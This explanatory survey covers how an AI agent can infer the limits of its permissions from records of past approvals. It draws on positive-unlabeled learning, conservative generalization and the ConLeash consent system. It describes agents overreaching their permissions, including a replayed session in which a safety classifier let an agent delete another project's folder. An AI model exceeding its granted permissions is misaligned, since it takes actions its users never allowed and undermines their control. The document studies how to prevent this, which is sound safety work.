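The estimated total is too low for both managers. The approved acts come mostly from the kinds the assistant proposes most often, so their average proposal probability exceeds the true *c* (42% for Manager B and 30% for Manager A). If the features fully determine what the manager permits, the excess equals the variance of the proposal probability among permitted acts, divided by *c*. Any unevenness in the agent's proposals therefore lowers the estimated total and leads to needless asking. The individual rows are also distorted, with the estimate for replies to colleagues higher than the number of occasions and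 the estimate for payments at 4 out of 50.

The agent overestimates its permissions, instead of underestimating them, if the record lacks a feature that matters to the principal. In the earlier refund example, the manager would approve only the 50 refunds for valued clients, and the assistant got 20 approvals and 2 refusals. If the refusals are dropped and every entry reads only "refund", each of the 100 refunds has a 20% chance of a stored approval. The agent then estimates *c* at 20% and, after the correction, concludes that all 100 refunds are permitted. The same agent can thus overestimate its permissions within a kind of act it proposes selectively while underestimating them for kinds it never proposes.

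### Labeling that depends on known features

Bekker and colleagues replace the constant with a function, the propensity *e*(*x*), which gives the chance that a positive has a label. Under their *selected at random* assumption, this chance may depend only on the positive's features. For an agent, the propensity is the probability that it proposes a permitted act multiplied by the chance that the system keeps the approval.

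If the propensities are known, an approval with *e* = 0.1 represents ten permitted acts, nine of them unlabeled. The method first treats all unlabeled acts as forbidden. Then, for each approval with *e* = 0.1, it adds ten permitted acts and subtracts nine forbidden ones. On average, this gives a classifier the same error score as a complete record would. Ordinary inverse-probability weighting doesn't work here because forbidden acts have no chance of a label. The method uses only the propensities of the approved acts, so a developer could store one number beside each approval. Permitted acts with a propensity of zero still count as forbidden, since no approval represents them.

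Underestimating a propensity can do more damage than overestimating it. Suppose the true value is 0.2, so each approval should count as five permitted acts. If the system stores 0.1, each approval counts as ten, and the estimated permitted set doubles. If it stores 0.4, the estimate halves. An overestimate can at worst shrink the estimated set to the approved acts themselves, but an underestimate can inflate it without limit, so the agent may overreach.

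A user can approve a command once or save a rule by adding "don't ask again", and probably saves a rule more readily for commands they would approve every time. This adds a further difficulty because the developer can log the agent's proposal probability but not the user's chance of saving the rule. Bekker and colleagues call labeling *selected not at random* when it depends on how likely an example is to be positive, even among examples with identical features, and their method doesn't cover it. They give the case of a moderately interesting web page that a reader might like on some days and not on others.

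### Estimating the propensities

When the propensities are unknown, Bekker and colleagues estimate them together with the classifier. They assume that the propensity depends only on certain features, which the developer can name in advance. The procedure starts with a rough classifier *f* and a rough propensity model *e*, and gives each unlabeled example this probability of being positive:

*f*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *f e*).

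With *f* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.5, the result is 43%, as in the second row of the 1,000-act table. The procedure then refits both models to these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the results converge.

They tested the method on eight datasets, including newsgroup posts, census records and hospital readmissions. They added four artificial yes-or-no features to each dataset, and these features alone determined the propensity, which ranged between 0.2 and 0.8. Their method ranked positives above negatives significantly better than two methods that assume completely random labeling, and better than treating every unlabeled example as negative. Treating every unlabeled example as negative sometimes beat the completely-at-random methods. Those methods are designed to label the right proportion of examples positive, so if they label the wrong examples, they produce false positives as well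 as false negatives. Treating the unlabeled examples as negative produces mainly false negatives, which would make an agent ask when it doesn't need to.

The estimated propensities had a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset, and often close to zero. An error below 0.1 is easy to achieve, since a constant guess of 0.5 would never have an error above 0.09 with propensities in this range. The tests were also easier than learning from an agent's record would be, because the method was given the features that determined the labeling, and every positive had at least a 20% chance of being labeled. An agent that proposes acts according to their estimated chance of approval uses the same features to choose proposals as to estimate what the principal permits, and there are many acts it will never propose.

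### What the record leaves unidentified

If nobody knows how the labeling works, only the product of two quantities can be estimated from the record, namely the share of acts the principal permits and the share of those the agent proposes. A 30% chance of a stored approval could mean that the principal permits 60% of such acts and the agent proposes half of those, or that the principal permits all of them and the agent proposes 30%. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, note that the two cannot in general be separated.

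An agent can separate its chance of proposing an action from the principal's chance of approving it if both follow logistic curves, but the data still don't show which curve is which. Rejchel and colleagues assume that the curve for being positive, which here means approval, has the larger coefficients and so responds more strongly to the features. An agent with a sharp confidence cutoff may well break that assumption, because its proposals can switch from never to always over a narrow range while the principal's approval changes gradually. The method would then swap the curves, and the agent would mistake its own habits for the principal's wishes.

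Bekker and Davis (2018) describe a related problem, in which a model can explain the data perfectly by setting every propensity to 1 and treating every unlabeled example as negative. To avoid this, they shrink the estimated propensities in every round, which makes the classifier more inclined to call examples positive. In their tests with completely random labeling, their estimate of the share of positives was off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for the Elkan and Noto estimator.

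More recent methods face the same difficulty. *PUe* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the propensities, because they are typically unknown.

### Asking when silence is ambiguous

An agent can also add to its record by asking more questions. In *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026) study a learner that chooses which examples to ask about. If an example is positive, the learner is told so with probability *ω*, and it is told nothing if the example is negative. An assistant would be in this position if its manager answered only some of the requests they approve of and ignored all the others.

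Silence is weaker evidence than a refusal. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of being permitted. If the manager answers 80% of the requests they approve of, silence lowers that chance to 17%. If they answer only 10%, the chance falls only to 47%.

The learner starts with a family of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and asks only about examples on which the remaining candidates disagree. A positive answer eliminates every candidate that excludes the example, but silence on a single example eliminates none. Positive answers therefore can't eliminate the rule that permits everything. If the learner knows the overall share of positives, it first discards candidates that include noticeably more than that. Otherwise it first estimates *ω* by asking about examples that all the remaining candidates include and counting how many are answered. The office assistant could ask about meeting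 replies that the manager is sure to want. A low response rate on disputed acts would then suggest that many of them are forbidden, and the learner would lower its upper limit on the permitted share.

Mansouri and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of questions this takes, and the limit grows in proportion to 1/*ω*. It is ten times as high for a manager who answers one in ten of the requests they approve of as for one who answers all of them. If the learner doesn't know the share of positives in advance, part of the limit also grows with the inverse square of that share. This part is at least 25 times as large when the principal permits 10% of acts instead of 50%.

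Two of their assumptions fit permissions badly. First, they use the same coin for every positive, which is the completely-at-random assumption, but a manager may answer routine requests and put off unusual ones. Second, they assume that no example ever recurs exactly, but an assistant may want to clear the same archive folder every month. In their model, asking again about an unanswered example never gets an answer, so one missed answer could permanently hide a common permission. They suggest, as a possible remedy, letting the learner decline to classify examples that recur, which for an agent would mean continuing to ask each time.

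### What discarding failures costs

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) measured what a learner loses when it keeps only its successes. A small language model read messages from bank customers and chose one of ten options for each. A log of 5,000 interactions recorded whether each choice was right. Yuan then trained one copy of the model on only the right choices and another on both the right and wrong ones.

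The copy trained on successes reached 90.5% accuracy, and the copy trained on both successes and failures averaged 93.1% over three runs. The first was also more overconfident, with a typical gap of 7.8 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, against 2.5 for the second. This matters most to a system that acts alone above a confidence threshold. With the threshold at 95%, the first copy would act on 916 of every 1,000 messages and get about 53 of them wrong, while the second would act on 743 and get about 10 wrong. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the second could act on 95.7% of messages and the first on 88.8%, so the second copy's advantage was not just caution.

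The loss was much greater on a second dataset, about emotions in text, where the original model was right only 54% of the time. In a single run on that dataset, discarding failures lowered accuracy by 21.7 points. With only 500 banking interactions, accuracy was about the same either way, but the copy trained on successes was still more overconfident.

Some of the discarded failures worked like prohibitions. In the banking data, the option "other" was always wrong, and choosing it accounted for 698 of the 2,593 failures. A learner that sees only confirmed choices never sees "other" among them, but it also gets no direct evidence that "other" is wrong. Similarly, an agent that has only a list of grants gets no direct evidence that its principal always refuses a particular act.

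The feedback was simulated, and Yuan trained the successes-only copy once in each setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap could be larger for permissions because approving one reply doesn't forbid any other act, whereas each bank message had exactly one right option, so a confirmation also ruled out the other nine.

How much information is lost by discarding failures also depends on whether there are any to discard. About 58% of the failures in Yuan's log came from options other than the model's first choice, which it tried only because the set-up included some randomness. The office assistant has 300 approvals and no refusals, so deleting refusals would have lost no information so far. Storing refusals becomes useful once the assistant proposes acts that the manager might refuse.

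## Rules that extend approvals as little as possible

An agent whose record holds only approvals can learn from a new entry that its inferred boundary is too narrow, but never that it is too wide. Suppose the office assistant is choosing among three rules: it may send replies to colleagues, it may send any reply, or it may do anything in the office. The manager permits any reply but nothing else. If the assistant starts with colleagues only, the first approved reply to a client contradicts its rule, and it moves to a wider one. If it starts with "anything in the office", every approval fits its rule, and it has no reason to change.

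The cautious response is *conservative generalization*, in which the agent treats an act as permitted only if every rule consistent with the record would allow it.

### Why positive examples can't correct a guess that is too wide

*Language Identification in the Limit* (Gold, 1967) set out the problem, and *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that followed. In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings. The learner sees strings from the language one at a time, in any order, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct language and never changes its guess again, though it need not know when this has happened. For permissions, the strings are acts, the language is the set of permitted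 acts, and the strings the learner sees are the approved acts.

A learner can succeed on all finite languages by always guessing that the language consists of exactly the strings it has seen. Gold showed that if the possible languages include all the finite ones and at least one infinite one, no learner can succeed on all of them.

The same difficulty arises with payments. Suppose the manager has either a limit of some whole number of dollars or no limit. To be right about a manager with no limit, the assistant must at some point conclude "no limit". By then it has seen finitely many payments, the largest being, for example, $400. A manager with a $400 limit would have approved the same payments, and every later approval from that manager would also fit "no limit". The assistant could go back to concluding that the limit is $400 after a long run of smaller payments. But if the manager has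 no limit and then approves a $500 invoice, the assistant must change its conclusion again, and it may never settle on one.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which families of languages a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Each language must have a finite set of its own strings that no narrower language in the family also contains. Once the learner has seen that set, it can adopt the language without over-generalizing. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), this condition is essentially what lets a learner avoid over-generalizing without negative examples. "No limit" has no such set, because any finite list of approved payments also fits a limit equal to the largest payment. If the manager's limit could only be $100, $500 or none, a single approved payment of $501 would show that there is no limit.

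*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative" and relaxes the test by letting the learner keep a short list of guesses. For payments, the two guesses "up to the largest amount approved so far" and "no limit" are enough, because for every manager, one of them is eventually right. But an assistant holding both guesses still has to ask before paying more than it ever has.

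Johnson (2004) describes how Gold's theorem came to be used in the debate over whether grammar is innate. The argument is that if children get no negative information, an inborn ability must keep them out of situations where they would need it. Johnson notes that views differ on exactly what the theorem shows. For an agent, the developer has to supply the corresponding restriction by deciding which rules the agent may consider.

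An approval record is also less complete than the data in Gold's model, where every string in the language eventually appears. The record omits any permitted act that the agent never proposes.

### The smallest consistent rule

Let *H* be the list of candidate rules, each of them a set of acts, and let *R* be the set of approved acts. Conservative generalization permits the acts in

*C*(*R*) = the intersection of all rules *h* in *H* that contain *R*.

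If the permitted set *P* is one of the rules in *H*, and the answers are correct, then *P* contains *R* and is one of the sets in the intersection. So *C*(*R*) lies inside *P*, and the agent never overreaches. Unlike inferences from the approval rate, this argument holds no matter how the agent chose its proposals.

Lange and colleagues describe learners that work this way, keeping the candidate languages that fit the examples and guessing their intersection. Such a learner succeeds in Gold's sense if each string belongs to only finitely many languages in the family. If the learner can also compute which languages those are, it doesn't need to store the examples. After each new example, it can drop the languages that don't contain it and remember only the rest.

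The intersection of the rules that fit the approvals may not be a rule in *H*. Suppose *H* contains "replies to colleagues" and "replies under 100 words", and the manager approves a short reply to a colleague. Both rules fit, neither contains the other, and there is no single smallest rule. The assistant can still send short replies to colleagues, since both rules allow them. A unique smallest rule exists for every set of approvals when the intersection of any rules in *H* is also in *H*. Folder rules have this property, except when the intersection is empty, because any two folders are either nested or separate. If the manager approves reading one file in /sales/2025 and another in /sales/2026, the smallest folder rule that fits is /sales.

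The size of the intersection depends heavily on which rules the developer puts in *H*. Suppose the manager has approved payments of $20, $60 and $150. If the permitted amounts form a single range, the smallest rule that fits the record is $20 to $150. If they might form two ranges, then "$20 to $60, and $150" and "$20, and $60 to $150" both fit. The only amounts that both rules allow are the three already approved, so the assistant can only repeat those. Each further approval would add only its own amount, because for every gap between approved amounts some pair of ranges leaves it out.

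However, an agent can find another permitted act without identifying the whole permitted set. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, shows that a learner can eventually produce only new, valid strings even where Gold's theorem rules out identification. The learner goes through a numbered list of infinite candidate languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier language that fits them. The critical languages are nested, and the learner takes its next string from the smallest one it has considered so far. After some finite time the true language is critical, and every smaller critical language lies inside it.

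Before that time the learner may produce invalid strings, and it can't tell when the time has passed, so the method is unsuitable for deciding whether to delete a client's folder. The method also finds only part of the language. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports a proof that generation "with breadth" (roughly, covering the whole language) is as hard as identifying the language. Finding some further permitted acts can therefore be much easier for an agent than finding them all.

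### Fitting a rectangle

Suppose the manager accepts meetings that start between 9:00 and 16:00 and last between 15 and 90 minutes, and refuses all others. On a chart of start time against length, the permitted meetings form a rectangle. The assistant doesn't know where the sides are, so it uses the smallest rectangle that contains all the approved meetings.

If the permitted set is a rectangle and the manager answers correctly, the assistant's rectangle always lies inside it. The assistant's only possible error is asking needlessly about a meeting in the margin between the two. We can bound this error by laying a strip along the inside of each side of the permitted rectangle, just wide enough that a proposal falls in it with probability *ε*/4. If every strip contains at least one proposal, the assistant's rectangle reaches into all four, so the margin lies within the strips and has a probability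 of at most *ε*.

The chance that *n* independent proposals all miss a given strip is (1 − *ε*/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*εn*/4). The chance that they miss at least one of the four is therefore no more than 4e^(−*εn*/4). Setting this equal to *δ*, the accepted risk of failure, gives

*n* = (4/*ε*) ln(4/*δ*).

For 5% error with 95% confidence, *n* is 80 × ln 80, or about 351 proposals. Refused proposals count towards the total, although the assistant doesn't use them to draw the rectangle. Each extra dimension adds two sides, so ten dimensions would take about 2,400 proposals.

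The 5% applies to acts drawn from the same distribution as the proposals. If the assistant has proposed only morning meetings, its rectangle ends at noon. If half of next month's invitations are for the afternoon, it will ask about all of them, even though the manager would accept most. Under these assumptions, the only harm from selection is that the assistant asks when it doesn't need to.

Protection against overreach comes from the assumed shape of the permitted set, not the number of approvals. Permanent deletion of a client folder needed about 21,600 approvals when nothing connected one act to another. If the permitted set is assumed to be a rectangle, two approvals are enough to make the assistant certain that a third act is permitted. For example, if the manager approves a 30-minute meeting at 10:00 and an hour at 15:00, the assistant may book 45 minutes at 12:30. If the manager has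 lunch at 12:30, the permitted set has a hole there, so the assistant overreaches. A stored refusal of a lunchtime meeting would fall inside the rectangle and reveal the mistake.

Wrong answers also distort these rules more than they distort an approval rate. If the manager approves a 21:00 meeting without reading the prompt, the rectangle stretches to cover the whole evening.

### When two approvals combine badly

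Suppose the manager has approved sharing a level-3 file, the most sensitive kind, with 2 people and a level-1 file with 50 people. The smallest rectangle runs from level 1 to level 3 and from 2 to 50 people, so it also covers sharing a level-3 file with 50 people. The manager never agreed to that combination, and may have accepted the sensitive file only because the audience was small.

A safer rule extends an approval only to acts that are no riskier on every dimension. The agent may do act *a* without asking if the record contains an approved act *b* such that

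level(*a*) ≤ level(*b*) and people(*a*) ≤ people(*b*).

Both conditions have to hold for the same approved act, so the agent can't combine the sensitivity from one approval with the audience from another.

| Act | Smallest rectangle | No riskier on every dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 3, 2 people (approved) | allow | allow |
| Level 1, 50 people (approved) | allow | allow |
| Level 3, 50 people | allow | ask |
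| Level 2, 10 people | allow | ask |
| Level 1, 1 person | ask | allow |

Three levels and up to 50 people give 150 combinations. The rectangle covers 147, and the no-riskier rule covers 54. The latter rule assumes that a manager who permits an act also permits every act that is no riskier on any dimension. If that is true and the answers are correct, the rule never overreaches, by the same argument as before.

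In exchange, the agent loses the guarantee that 351 proposals are enough for 5% error. When sensitivity and audience both vary finely, the boundary between permitted and forbidden acts can have any number of steps, each a different trade-off between the two. If, for any two acts in the agent's work, one is more sensitive and the other has a riskier audience, the agent can't infer anything about the rest from the approval of one act. No fixed number of proposals therefore guarantees 5% error for every pattern of work.

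Safety now depends on which dimensions the rule compares. Sharing a level-3 file with one journalist involves a smaller audience than the approved 2 people, so the rule allows it unless "inside or outside the company" is also a dimension. The rule can also be wrong about which direction along a dimension is riskier. Fewer recipients usually means less risk, but telling only 2 of 10 attendees about a change of meeting room causes more trouble than telling all 10. Adding dimensions reduces overreach but makes the agent ask more questions, because a new act must then be no riskier than an approved one on more dimensions.

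### Why one-class classifiers find common proposals

*One-class classification* draws a boundary around positive examples without a list of rules. *Support vector data description* looks for the smallest sphere that contains the examples, but lets some fall outside at a price. With examples *xᵢ*, center *a* and radius *r*, it minimizes

*r*² + *K* Σ *ξᵢ*, where ‖*xᵢ* − *a*‖² ≤ *r*² + *ξᵢ* and *ξᵢ* ≥ 0.

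Each *ξᵢ* measures how far an example lies outside the boundary, and the constant *K* sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The *one-class support vector machine* instead separates the examples from the origin with a flat surface placed as far from the origin as possible. A parameter *ν* caps the share of examples left on the wrong side. Both methods usually apply a *kernel*, a measure of similarity that lets the boundary bend around clusters.

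These methods don't reproduce the no-riskier rule. In the file-sharing example, the smallest circle around the two approved acts is centered on sharing a level-2 file with 26 people and has a radius of about 24 in these units. It passes through all four corners of the rectangle, one of which is sharing a level-3 file with 50 people. It would even cover sharing a level-4 file with 26 people, if level-4 files existed. Rescaling the axes would change which acts fall inside the circle, although the manager's wishes would be the same.

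More seriously, the boundary follows the density of the approvals, and an act can be rare among them only because the agent seldom proposes it. With *ν* at 5%, up to 15 of the office assistant's 300 approvals may fall outside the boundary, and the two payments are likely to be among them. The assistant would then ask again about payments the manager has already approved. Meanwhile, a reply that mentions a colleague's salary may fall inside because it resembles the 280 approved replies to colleagues.

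If the assistant proposed 30 more payments next month and the manager approved them all, a one-class method's boundary would probably expand to include payments, even if the manager had always been happy with them. The boundary shows which proposals are common rather than where permission ends. One-class methods are still useful for detecting that an act is unlike anything in the record, so that the assistant can ask about it.

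### Conservative concepts

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the problem more generally under the name "conservative concepts". In its example, a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects has to make screwdrivers. The simplest concept of a screwdriver may include extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper to produce. The smallest concept includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers the system has seen, so it can't make any new ones. The goal is a concept between these extremes that leads the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

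Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the choice with numbers. Someone answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "primes between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. If these are the only candidates, a conservative learner can add 7, 11 and 17, because all three rules include them. If "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is also a candidate, the learner can add nothing.

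One proposal by Taylor and colleagues defines the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances. If an instance counts as ambiguous when the rules on a list of plausible rules disagree about it, this is conservative generalization. They connect the proposal to inductive ambiguity identification, the problem of getting a system to detect when its training data don't settle a case and ask about it. They illustrate this with a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training pictures, the Soviet tanks were all in sunshine and the American tanks were all under cloud, so it learned to judge brightness. A better learner would have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days.

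Taylor and colleagues worry especially about systems that search for the best way to meet an objective, because such a search tends to find the edge cases. The same problem arises with permissions. An assistant that has to get a level-3 file to 50 people by noon will look for a rule that allows it, and the faulty corner of the rectangle does. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that an optimizer will often set variables to extreme values when its objective omits them. For an agent, those variables would be the risk dimensions missing from its rule.

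They also find problems with the obvious ways to learn such a concept. Choosing the object that a classifier rates most confidently as a screwdriver leads to adversarial examples, which a network classifies confidently but wrongly. Training a second network to tell new objects from real examples may set too strict a standard, because a system might detect differences it can't reproduce, such as an exact shade of paint. A third idea is to imitate only the important features of the examples, but the method that selects those features may have its own edge cases.

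*Learning a concept using only positive examples* drops the negative examples. Its example is a system that makes burritos in a nanofactory. The goal is to mark out a region that contains no edge cases, rather than to sort every possible object into burritos and non-burritos. An agent using this approach would leave most acts undecided and ask about them.

Taylor and colleagues leave open what counts as a reasonable conservative concept and whether this is a natural category. For tool calls, a developer can avoid the general question by fixing a few dimensions in advance and letting the user choose how far each approval extends.

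### ConLeash

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind called ConLeash. It sits between an agent and the tools the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface to file systems, email and web services. Many agent programs let the user choose only between allowing such a tool once and always allowing it. If a user always allows a search tool so that the agent can look for prices in a sales folder, the agent can also search the entire home directory.

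ConLeash describes each tool call on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Where the data comes from | an exact resource, its parent folder, the local machine, the internal network, the public internet or the agent's own context |
| Where the data goes | the same locations |
| Sensitivity | sensitive ("tainted") or not |
| Effects | any combination of reading, writing, deleting, running code and starting processes |

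Locations are ordered by containment, so a file falls within its folder and the folder within the local machine. Sensitivity and effects are sets, so permission to read and write includes permission to read. Under the no-riskier rule, a new call *φ* falls within an earlier permission *φ*′, written *φ* ⊑ *φ*′, only if it does so on all four dimensions. Permission to read ordinary files in the project folder covers reading another ordinary file there, but not reading a file of passwords in the same folder or deleting a file.

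If a call falls within an existing permission, it runs without a prompt. If it breaks a prohibition the user has stated in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", ConLeash blocks it whatever else the user has allowed. In other cases, ConLeash applies the most specific rules that cover the call, and asks the user if those rules conflict or if no rule covers it.

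ConLeash also tracks sensitivity from one step to the next. In the paper's main example, an agent finds a sensitive file in the home directory, compresses it and tries to email the archive. The archive inherits the original file's label, so the prohibition still applies. ConLeash always labels the output of a call that runs arbitrary code as sensitive, because it can't determine what the code did.

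When ConLeash prompts the user, it offers several scopes. For a call that reads /project/src/lib/utils.py, the choices might be that file, everything in /project/src/lib, or everything under /project/src. The user's choice becomes a permanent rule. A wider scope doesn't change which effects are permitted, so a user who allows reading throughout /project/src has not allowed writing there.

Li and colleagues also describe an ideal version that would look for the fewest rules that explain the user's past answers. It would merge approvals for two files in a folder into one rule for the folder. This favors simple rules, which may be far wider than the narrowest rule consistent with those answers. If every past answer is an approval, nothing in this objective prevents the rules from growing very wide. In practice, ConLeash leaves the choice to the user, who can see what a wider rule would allow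 before granting it.

Refusals need the opposite treatment from approvals. If the manager refuses to share a level-2 file with 10 people, riskier acts are presumably forbidden too, but safer ones may be fine. In Li and colleagues' check, however, a stored refusal covers calls that fall within the refused one, just as an approval does. A user who refuses a broad request could therefore block narrower requests they would have accepted, so the agent would avoid permitted actions rather than overreach.

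The four dimensions also omit the amount of a payment and the number of recipients, so an external email to 2 people can have the same values as one to 50. The user can distinguish the two by choosing an option that names the recipients.

### How well ConLeash worked

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on ConsentBench, which contains 984 sequences of tool calls with 3,538 steps. Every call stayed within earlier permissions in 203 sequences, a call went beyond them in 640, and a call broke a stated prohibition in 141. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of steps. It let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught all 1,440 calls that exceeded an earlier permission.

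Most errors came from the language model that assigns values on the four dimensions. It sometimes labeled a call more strictly than an earlier, similar one, which would have prompted the user unnecessarily. ConLeash got every step right in 96.1% of sequences that involved a single tool server and 82.6% of those that involved several. It also missed 15 of 356 violations of stated prohibitions, largely because its rule language couldn't express the prohibitions. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events because it couldn't tell internal from external email domains.

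A language model wrote the benchmark's sequences, and the researchers derived the correct consent labels by running ConLeash's own decision procedure with a simulated user who always grants lasting permission. The 98.2% figure therefore measures how reliably the system applies its rule, not how often that rule matches what people want. If the four dimensions omit something users care about, the labels omit it too. Payments are almost untested because the financial operations category has only two sequences, and neither includes an escalation.

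The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls in these sessions, they marked 291 as going beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of these, or 95.5%. None were detected when the user's approval was treated as lasting permission for the whole tool. Claude Code's Auto mode, which uses a model to classify calls as safe or unsafe, stopped six. Li and colleagues note that Auto mode screens for calls that are dangerous in themselves and was not designed to track earlier consent. In one session, Auto mode allowed an agent working on one project to delete another project's folder, classifying the deletion as a local file operation.

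The researchers marked these 291 calls as boundary crossings by ConLeash's own definition. A crossing is not necessarily overreach, and the developers might have approved many of these calls. The 278 detections would have meant between five and six prompts per session.

In a study with 16 participants, Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with the usual choice of allow, deny or always allow. Each person completed three recorded tasks with each interface. In one task, the agent sent a project update to the requested addresses and then emailed confidential revenue figures to outsiders. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the other interface. The lasting permissions in ConLeash were always limited in scope and let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

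In three more tasks with a live agent, participants wrote their own prohibitions. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

The sessions lasted about an hour and one of the researchers moderated them by video, so they can't show how people choose scopes after months of prompts. This matters because 13 of the 16 participants said beforehand that they use "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and a tired user can pick a wide scope as easily as a narrow one. Participants were more confident that later actions would stay within what they had intended, with a median rating of 5 out of 5 compared with 3, but the researchers didn't check that confidence by asking participants about the individual acts their chosen scopes would allow.

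## Choosing proposals in order to find the boundary

If an assistant adopts the narrowest rule consistent with its record and proposes only acts that rule already covers, it will never extend the rule, however many approvals it collects. To learn where its permission ends, it has to propose acts for which it can't predict the manager's answer, and the manager will refuse some of them.

*Active learning* is the study of learners that pick their own questions. In the pool-based version, the learner has a collection of unlabeled cases and chooses which to ask about. In the streaming version, cases arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to ask about each. A common strategy is to ask where the learner is least certain. *Active Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Ghasemi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2016) adapts this strategy to records that start with only positive examples.

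### A spending limit with 1,024 possible values

Suppose the manager will approve any ordinary invoice up to a fixed limit, which is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024. The assistant first proposes a payment of $513. If the manager approves it, the limit is between $513 and $1,024, and if the manager refuses, it is between $1 and $512, so 512 possible limits remain either way. Each further proposal in the middle of the remaining range halves it again, so the assistant finds the limit after ten proposals in total.

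If the limit is $300, the manager refuses $513, approves $257, refuses $385 and $321, approves $289, refuses $305, approves $297, refuses $301, and approves $299 and $300. Half of the answers are refusals, which is also the average if all limits are equally likely.

An assistant that never proposes more than its highest approved amount, $60, has a 100% approval rate but learns nothing more about the limit. A manager with any limit from $60 to $1,024 would approve all its proposals, so 965 limits remain possible however many more approvals it gets.

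Well-chosen questions also take less of the manager's time. At ten seconds per answer, ten questions take less than two minutes, while the office assistant's 300 approvals took 50 minutes. The assistant can even stop after five questions, when the remaining range is $32 wide. If an invoice in that range arrives once a year, asking about it then takes less time than asking five more questions now.

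One mistaken approval can make the search fail. If the manager approves $513 without reading the prompt, the assistant proposes only higher amounts from then on, gets nine refusals in a row, and concludes that the limit is $513 when it is actually $300. Proposing $513 a second time would probably reveal the mistake, but it would require one more question.

### Fewer refusals, more questions

A manager who has just refused five payments may start to doubt the assistant's judgment, and may take back permissions or stop using the assistant. Counting only questions ignores this risk, because it treats an approval and a refusal the same. But the assistant can get fewer refusals by asking more questions.

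Each possible limit has to lead to a different sequence of answers, or the assistant couldn't tell it from the others. With *q* questions and at most *r* refusals, the number of different sequences is

C(*q*, 0) + C(*q*, 1) + … + C(*q*, *r*),

where C(*q*, *i*) is the number of ways to place *i* refusals among *q* answers. The assistant needs the smallest *q* for which this sum reaches 1,024.

| Most refusals the assistant will risk | Questions needed in the worst case |
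| --- | --- |
| 0 | can't find the limit |
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can be refused only once, it has to raise its proposal a dollar at a time until the manager says no. If it can be refused twice, it can raise the amount in steps of $45, $44, $43 and so on until the first refusal, then return to the last approved amount and climb in single dollars. Allowing a second and third refusal accounts for most of the reduction in questions, so a developer worried about trust could cap refusals at three and accept up to 19 questions.

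A refused proposal is also much less serious than overreach, since no money leaves the account. The manager will probably mind the proposal less if the assistant says it is unsure than if it presents the payment as routine.

### Apple tasting

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied a learner whose mistakes count while it learns. The learner examines apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter, which often gets no correction on messages it marks as spam because users don't check them.

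Suppose that a learner who saw the truth about every apple would taste at most *M*₊ rotten apples and discard at most *M*₋ good ones. With feedback only from tasting, the original paper's method makes at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* *M*₋)

mistakes on average over *T* apples. The second term is the price of exploring. It has the size one would expect if the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with a small probability *p*. This adds at most *pT* rotten apples. Each of the *M*₋ errors about good apples now lasts until the learner happens to taste one, which costs about 1/*p* good apples. The sum *pT* + *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* *M*₋).

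For *M*₋ = 1 and 10,000 apples, the learner should taste 1% of the apples it would otherwise discard, and exploring causes up to 200 mistakes. For a million apples, it should taste 0.1%, which causes up to 2,000 mistakes. The maximum number of mistakes rises, but it falls from 2% to 0.2% as a share of all the apples. Raman and colleagues also report a lower bound that grows with √*T* for problems where a learner can't avoid errors in both directions, so better methods can't eliminate these mistakes altogether.

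The number of mistakes depends heavily on whether the learner is looking for one bad item or one good one. If only one item is bad, the learner can taste everything and make one mistake. If only one is good, it has to taste many bad ones or risk missing the good one every time it appears. Similarly, an assistant whose manager permits everything except one act could do everything and learn the exception from one complaint. The bound counts this as one mistake however serious the act is, even if it is deleting the client archive.

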